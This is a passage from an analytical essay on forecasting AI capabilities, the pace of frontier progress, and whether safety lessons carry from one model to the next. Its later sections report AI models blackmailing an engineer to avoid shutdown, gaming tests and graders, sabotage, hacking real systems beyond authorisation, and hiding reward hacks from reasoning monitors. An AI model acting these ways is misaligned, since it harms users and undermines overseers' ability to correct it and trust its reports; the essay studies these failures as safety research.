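A forecast for a newly trained network can be accurate and still understate what the finished product can do, because developers go on to train the network to follow instructions and to reason, and users add prompts and tools. Zhang and colleagues found that these additions matter much more for some abilities than for others. Networks fresh from initial training came close to the best finished models on questions of professional knowledge, but were far behind in maths and in following instructions.

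Zhang and colleagues estimate that the scores attainable by a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% among the earliest models in their data to 94% among the latest in maths, and from 15% to 52% in professional knowledge. The estimates hold model size fixed but not data or compute, so later training explains only part of the rise. Still, an early forecast of what a model of that size could do in maths would have been badly wrong.

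People can forecast the gain from a technique they already have. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to predict how much stronger ones would gain from writing out their reasoning before answering maths problems, and the predictions were fairly accurate. The gain from a new technique is harder to forecast. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method that has judges compare pairs of models' answers to tests that have become too easy, and uses the comparisons to predict the abilities of models half a year newer. It generally worked. But a change in training produced the reasoning models of early 2025, and the method underestimated their maths ability, so forecasts of this kind are most likely to fail when progress is fastest.

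Fine-tuning by users raises a similar problem. Snell and colleagues sometimes needed only a few hundred examples to bring out an ability that the same model didn't show with an ordinary prompt. They don't know whether fine-tuning teaches the ability or uncovers one the model already had, but the risk is the same either way. A developer worried about misuse should forecast what the model can do after someone has fine-tuned it, given it tools and let it try many times. There is little evidence on such uses, though Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict GPT-4's overall scores on two benchmarks of multi-step work. Programming ability was an important part of that prediction. Neither of the 2026 studies of hints and expert solutions tested models as agents.

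### Abilities nobody thought to test

All these methods begin with a set of questions, and several also need worked solutions. Experts could write them for a danger that people can name, such as breaking into networks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, though they haven't tried this on safety tests.

Nobody can forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test for. Pooling benchmarks doesn't help, because the three numbers Ruan and colleagues use summarise eight existing tests and would miss any skill that varies independently of them. The benchmark-based scheme in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* has the same weakness. For example, its estimate of biological risk might combine graduate biology exams with a test of following instructions, while a new model might increase the risk by spotting mistakes in a user's laboratory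 work, which neither measures. The estimate would then stay below the threshold for repeating the human study that could have revealed the danger.

Signals inside a network might give some warning of new abilities without a test for each one. According to Barez and colleagues, monitoring a network's internals can reveal an ability before it shows in behaviour, if the mechanism behind it forms first. They also report a statistical model that uses measurements taken during training to predict whether a network will later hack its reward. Given one network that will and one that won't, the model identifies the one that will 82% of the time. But the researchers had already decided to look for reward hacking, so this result doesn't show that the method can warn of abilities nobody anticipated.

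*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) comes closer to a general alarm, using 466 small training runs of the kind that produce grokking. Alarms based on a single signal also went off in similar runs that never acquired the ability, and settings tuned under one set of conditions didn't carry over to another. A search for unknown abilities would need probes that work without labelled answers. One group of such probes seemed to work extremely well at first but then failed a preregistered test.

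The dangerous step in Yudkowsky's fable, altering people's brains directly, is one of these unlisted abilities. Forecasting the AI's scores on existing tests would not have led the programmers to look for it. For listed abilities, though, forecasts could help detect the concealment that he and Bostrom feared. Small models are probably too weak to hide what they can do, so if a large model scores far below a forecast based on them, its developers have reason to suspect that it is hiding its abilities.

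## Have frontier models improved in small steps?

Forecasts are easier to make and more useful when each new model is only a little stronger than the last. The size of the steps since 2020 depends on how quickly abilities grew and how often companies released models, and both have changed a lot.

### More releases from more companies

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, no other company offered anything comparable. Google and DeepMind had trained stronger models by early 2022, including Gopher and PaLM, but they mostly described them in papers and kept the models in-house. These are some of the main releases since then:

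| Date | Model | Months since the row above | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | | |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 29 | Further training on people's ratings of answers |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 4 | Far more training compute |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 12 | A second company roughly level with GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 6 | Reinforcement learning on long written reasoning |
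| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 7 | Over ten times o1's reinforcement-learning compute |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 4 | A training run much bigger than GPT-4's |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 3 | More training for long tasks with tools |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3 | More of the same |
| By May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 or less | A new, larger family of models |
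| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | About 6 | Upgrades within existing families |

The last gap is misleading, because several models came out between May and November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has a much longer list. It added more than 20 models from seven developers, three of them Chinese, to its results between March 2025 and May 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that even this list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

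New methods have spread quickly too. Four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so OpenAI had too little time alone with the method to get far ahead.

### A common scale for different benchmarks

No single benchmark covers the whole period. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore puts many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

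expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D, and the slope α sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the known scores, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. It fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

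Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes a little over four months. Subtracting the time between the two releases shows how far Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of the trend. If they were two months apart, it was about two months ahead. For comparison, AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the trend in Go.

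One can also project the trend from GPT-5, which came out 15 months before Fable 5.2. If GPT-5 was on the trend, the best model in November 2026 should have scored about 168. Fable 5.2 scored six points higher, which put it between five and six months ahead of the trend. That lead built up over several releases, so it looks more like faster growth than a single jump.

Growth at Anthropic may have been faster still. METR studied the company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main result, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that abilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and thought it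 also fitted a substantial jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR argued against a jump with no acceleration, but not against this combination.

A few models from one company can hardly separate these two readings. If the old rate is 14 points a year, a sudden jump of 14 points followed by that same rate gives a gain of 28 points after one year, and so does doubling the rate. The jump gives the larger gain at three months (17.5 points against 7) and the smaller gain at two years (42 against 56). The difference matters for learning from weaker systems, because a jump skips them, while a doubled rate halves the time developers have with each.

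*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the index, presents it as a way to detect rapid acceleration. The method is less suited to judging how much a given step matters. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of about 145, the step from 169 to 174 raises the expected score from 99.3% to 99.8%. On an equally steep test with a difficulty halfway between 169 and 174, the same step raises it from 37% to 63%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the gap from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the gap from 85 to 100. A smooth line on the index is good evidence that scores haven't jumped on benchmarks in general, but five points somewhere on the scale could still make the difference between a harmless system and a dangerous one.

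### Time horizons

METR's own measure, the 50% time horizon, has more intuitive units. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on most of the tasks. It then gives the tasks to a model, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

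The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average over different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first reported these figures in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues. The best models then had a horizon of around an hour, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. An increase from one hour to 27 over 20 months is 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is fairly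 close to the 3.6-month estimate despite the change of tasks.

How large the steps are depends on both the doubling time and the gap between releases:

| Gap between releases | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
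| 29 months (GPT-3 to ChatGPT) | 18 times | About 270 times |

A release every three months at the new rate brings as much growth per step as a release every six months did at the old rate. Companies now release models more often, but this has only roughly offset the faster growth. If a company waited a year between releases, its models' time horizon would go from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks, while staying on the smooth curve. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a new model.

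2025 was a fair test of whether progress would jump, because companies scaled up reinforcement learning enormously and finished several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* reports an earlier view that this might produce a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached just over a quarter of that. The horizon's doubling time in 2025 was around 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so growth sped up without a very large jump.

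The best candidate for a jump since then is Claude Opus 4.6. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, scored about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% interval for that score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A doubling time of 3.6 months would put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours, and the old seven-month pace would put it at 6.4. Both are inside the interval, so we can't tell from this measurement whether the model was on either trend or far above it. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to Cotra's original guess, though the harder tasks make the comparison rough.

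The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error of plausible size could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If such an error affects all models equally, it shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress.

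A more awkward problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could make a modest improvement look like a jump while models are progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range. It can't explain the fast growth since 2025, which took place above that range.

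METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. For its November report, METR added some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two at the top of its index.

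*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) turns this into a general objection. Naam compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If Naam is right, AI's usefulness at messy work is rising more gradually than the benchmarks suggest, which would help people who want to learn from weaker systems. The finding is less reassuring about dangers that resemble a clean task with a checkable result, as breaking into a computer often does.

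### Mathematics moved faster

An overall index can hide one ability that improves much faster than the rest. The clearest case is mathematics, where Christiano and Yudkowsky also managed to make different forecasts. In November 2021 Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would have the technical ability to do so by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records as reaching the gold-medal standard.

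Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but this is weak evidence about takeoff. Both men thought gold unlikely, though Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. If this were the only evidence, someone who had thought their views equally likely should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. The last step was also fairly small, since DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold.

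Progress after the Olympiad was much more striking. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, in November 2024, no model solved more than 2%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

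Percentages exaggerate changes in the middle of the scale, which is why a rise of 54 points in nine months looks like a break. Measured instead by the odds of solving a problem, meaning the number of problems solved for each one missed, performance rose from about 0.02 to 0.67 in the first 13 months and then to about 16 in the next nine. The odds therefore doubled every 2.6 months at first and every two months later, which is an acceleration but not a sudden change of pace.

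AI moved much faster on open problems, which went from almost out of reach to commonly solved. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven famous problems.) Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly because success on problems with known answers seemed a poor guide to whether AI could produce new insights. But OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to Todd, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems. Linford reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) that physicists appointed by OpenAI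 affirmed a computer-checked proof on another of the seven, though the "mass gap" half of that problem remains open.

Weaker mathematical systems did exist along the way. The Navier–Stokes result came 14 months after the Olympiad gold, and FrontierMath scores climbed throughout. But inferences from those systems to research ability failed. Mathematical proof is another all-or-nothing task, so a model can improve steadily at individual steps for a long time without proving anything new. A proof checker also lets a model keep the one success from thousands of attempts. Epoch AI notes that companies have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning can use them.

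Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to a large team entering a neglected field, and something similar may have happened here. This explanation is hard to test, because almost any field that has just moved quickly will look neglected. It also gives little reassurance about other abilities. Finding and exploiting software flaws has the same useful features as mathematics, since the attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and companies have strong reasons to improve their models' programming ability.

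### What surprised forecasters

Todd also scored other forecasts from the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI researchers were closer but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but revenue was already running at $100 billion a year in July. The forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on economic output or employment by now.

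Some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger, which collects the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by August 2026, and only the Olympiad gold had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90% of code. Events have also moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 that describes a takeoff during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, put measurable progress at about 65% of its pace. In July they raised this to about 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

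Todd says his forecasts were too slow because he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and AI stayed on the faster one. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether it would last. This matters for the dispute over jumps because it means most of the misses were about the slope of a fairly smooth line. It is still uncertain how long the faster trend will last. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold each year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. As of METR's November figures, it had not slowed.

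### Does heavy investment rule out a small project?

Investment has so far grown much as Christiano predicted. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, according to Todd's figures. Yudkowsky had said that companies passing $50 billion would be weak evidence for Christiano's view, and the largest have very probably done so.

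This investment makes it less likely that advanced AI will arrive suddenly from a small outside project. A team with a thousandth of the leaders' compute would need methods a thousand times as efficient to match them. Training efficiency has been tripling each year, so the team would have to find a little over six years of progress that hundreds of well-paid competitors had missed. Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data gave about a year and a half of progress. AlphaGo Zero got about ten years ahead, but in a game where DeepMind had little serious competition.

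The argument largely fails inside a large company. If its researchers found the same thousandfold improvement, they could immediately use it on the world's biggest computers. Investment makes it more likely that such discoveries have already been made, but it also increases the effect of any that remain. Competition limits how long one company stays ahead. Within about a week of Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. But if two companies make the same jump a week apart, there are still no systems of intermediate ability. And if investment makes surprises from outsiders less likely only while people do the research, the argument may weaken as AI takes over more of that work.

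### Models the public never sees

The public record also gets worse as models improve, and large jumps are the hardest kind of progress to measure promptly. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its older tasks. Its January 2026 update brought the total to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. A model that jumped far beyond existing benchmarks would therefore at first have no rating, or one with very wide error bars.

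Companies also have more capable models than the ones they release. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026), Linford describes a research system that ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. Outsiders learned of the model's ability from the proof, before they could test the model. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

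Developers therefore see smaller steps than everyone else. They can test saved copies and intermediate versions, while customers, governments and outside researchers can test only the released models. At the current rate of progress, if a company used a new model internally for a year before releasing it, its staff would see the horizon grow gradually, while the public would see a tenfold jump at release.

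## Have lessons from one model made the next one safer?

Developers who release a stronger model every few months have many chances to learn from each model before they finish the next. Frequent releases don't show that developers learned the right things, or that a fix to one model still worked in its successor. Some of the leading companies have built their safety plans on the premise that they can make each model safer by learning from the last, which requires both of these things to be true.

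### Companies that chose to iterate

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, and that it should deploy successively stronger systems to gain real-world experience with them.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, says the company used to think of AGI as a discontinuous moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI argues that if progress is discontinuous, developers can only practise for that moment, by treating present systems with more caution than their apparent power calls for. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI therefore favours iterative deployment, which means releasing successive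 systems and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer, though it adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

OpenAI's example of the old approach was GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had worked on that release, objected to this account. According to Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, so the release was already iterative. None of the caution had depended on expecting a jump. Brundage feared OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a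 version of OpenAI's page that calls the old level of caution "disproportionate", while the version above uses the milder "outsized".

Brundage's objection is sound whatever OpenAI's motives were. Continuous progress means there will be earlier systems to learn from. But it doesn't determine how careful a developer should be with each one, so a company can release models step by step and still hold one back.

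Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune, in the same article, that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, but he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. Time horizons are now growing so fast that even models released three months apart can differ a good deal.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which speaks only for its author, makes a different criticism, that continuous progress can still be very steep. OpenAI itself expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and expects the resulting world to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. Predicting a change that large doesn't make it manageable. The reply also argues that a scientific attitude doesn't require building the next system to find out what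 happens, because people can draw conclusions from existing evidence and have no duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a narrower assumption, "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually. This doesn't limit how fast abilities improve in calendar time. If research effort grew tenfold in a few months, abilities could improve very quickly without violating the assumption.

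### Reward hacking, ten years later

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested in 2016 that reward hacking might be rare or easy to correct in simple systems, and might get worse in more capable ones. Reward hacking became a common complaint once models began to write a lot of code, because a model can pass the tests that earn its reward without solving the problem they were meant to check.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes did this for paying customers. After working on the problem, Anthropic reported in May that its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks that invite them. It also published tests of these models for reward hacking and, for the first time, a detailed alignment assessment. Developers had found a failure in a released model, measured it and reduced it within a few months, much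 as was hoped in the 2016 paper.

The new models still take shortcuts at 0.35 times the earlier rate, so if people give them three times as many tasks, they will see about as many shortcuts as before.

Models still commonly game tasks in 2026. *Why do models task game* examines whether recent models from several developers, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code, do this out of crude habit or in a clumsy attempt to do what the user wants. Neither explanation was enough. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A habit would be easier to train away than behaviour that responds to the chance of getting caught. Google's newest model also tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, according to Dragan and Popa (2026) in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and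 safely*.

These models show that the industry has not carried a general fix from one generation to the next, although researchers named the problem ten years ago. Every company also has a commercial reason to solve it, because customers dislike code that only appears to work. The models come from different companies, so they don't show that Anthropic's fix stopped working.

Reward hacking can also have effects outside the task. In experiments at Anthropic in 2025, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding exercises then attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some of its work as an agent. Developers who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

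### Training that carried over

Anthropic had already seen the same gap between conversation and independent work. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to company email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work that followed.

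*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concludes that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for conversation, but not for a model that could act. The method stopped working because people started using the models differently, which is the kind of distributional shift that the 2016 agenda warned about.

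Kutasov and colleagues then compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in near-copies of the test dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
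| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Good advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row matters most because its training examples worked despite hardly resembling the test. In them, a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text modelled on the test. The explanations had to be good. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate rose to 19%. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour, while training on text modelled on the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on audits that the researchers had kept separate.

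Training a model on near-copies of a safety test can leave an overseer worse off. If it raises an unsafe model's pass rate from 20% to 95%, the same as a safe model's, without changing how the model behaves elsewhere, passing is no longer evidence of safety. Developers could accidentally produce the same result that Bostrom's AI achieved by deception. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that across the industry it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report.

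The released models allow a rough comparison. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the near-copies, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which had the broader training. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is about the best evidence for learning from one model to the next, because Anthropic discovered that its first repair was too narrow, replaced it and got better results in several later models.

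A perfect score is limited evidence, though. Kutasov and colleagues used older models for their experiments partly because those models' training data could not have included descriptions of the test, while newer models' data may. A test can also miss rare failures. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 such situations has a 95% chance of passing all 500 trials, yet it would misbehave about 100 times in a million situations.

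The gains also survived further reinforcement learning in an experiment with smaller models, but that training was itself aimed at harmlessness. A harder test would reward a model heavily for finishing tasks and check whether its good behaviour lasts. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. They also note that blackmail by current models wouldn't be catastrophic, and that their methods may work less well as models become more capable.

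### Known problems in real computer systems

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four real cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that one outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had also deliberately removed the safeguards against hacking, as is usual in such tests. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

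The configuration error explains much of this, since the models had been asked to break into something and told that it wasn't real. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents published with earlier models. The second is close to the fault behind the blackmail. One of the four cases involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, whose released version scored perfectly on the blackmail test. So developers had documented a weakness and largely removed it from one set of tests, but it still contributed to harm in a setting they had not planned.

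Anthropic's search for these cases shows how hard they can be to notice. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It came across the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, while assembling records for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such cases are rare, though most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The seven-month delay is less reassuring. At the rate METR reported in November, time horizons nearly quadruple in that time, so a lesson that takes that long to learn comes from a much weaker system than the one developers want to apply it to.

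Laboratory results have been much more promising. On 28 August, three days before Anthropic published its explanation, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reported that Claude, working on its own, had found training fixes for all ten kinds of alignment failure it was given, without making the trained models less capable. This could make correction much faster. But success meant better scores on public benchmarks, and Anthropic says it didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the condition in which lessons have most often failed to carry over.

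Lindsey (2026), writing from inside the company in December, is blunter. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that one kind of training carried over and another didn't. The two accounts suggest that good transfer is possible but not yet the normal result. Researchers can find out whether training has carried over only by testing the model in situations unlike the training, and they can't test situations nobody has imagined.

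### A correction that hid the failure

A repair can also make a failure harder to find. Developers read models' written reasoning to look for signs of cheating. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the answers associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

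If the features track hacks accurately, and training began with 100 hacks, the model mentioned about 89 of them and didn't mention about 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it mentioned 80 and didn't mention 46. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, but a count of only the mentioned hacks would have shown a 10% fall, and a search for hacking-related words would have shown a much bigger one. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the lower rate of mentions.

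Google caught this because it also measured the answers themselves, independently of what the model wrote about them. In that sense correction worked, and Google gives the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported the same kind of effect in March 2025, and a company that knows the lesson can still go against it by mistake in a complicated training system.

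Written reasoning may become less informative even if a developer never makes this mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguard that developers learned to rely on with one generation of models is getting weaker in the next. Lindsey's team now works on methods that inspect a network's internal activity instead.

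### Why was the risk low?

No misaligned AI has caused a catastrophe, but the lessons developers have learned may not be the reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on that record, and claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes a severe hidden misalignment in the current ones unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, experience with earlier models would be much less useful.

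METR reviewed this part of the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

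The reason the risk is low matters more than the agreement about its size. In simplified form, the risk is the product of three probabilities: that a model is seriously misaligned, that the safeguards fail, and that the model is then capable of causing a catastrophe. With invented values of 10%, 50% and 2%, the risk is 0.1%. If only the last value rises, to 60%, the risk becomes 3%. A low total is therefore little evidence about the first two factors when the third is very small. On METR's reading, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that people have learned to align models, and it will get no stronger until models can cause one.

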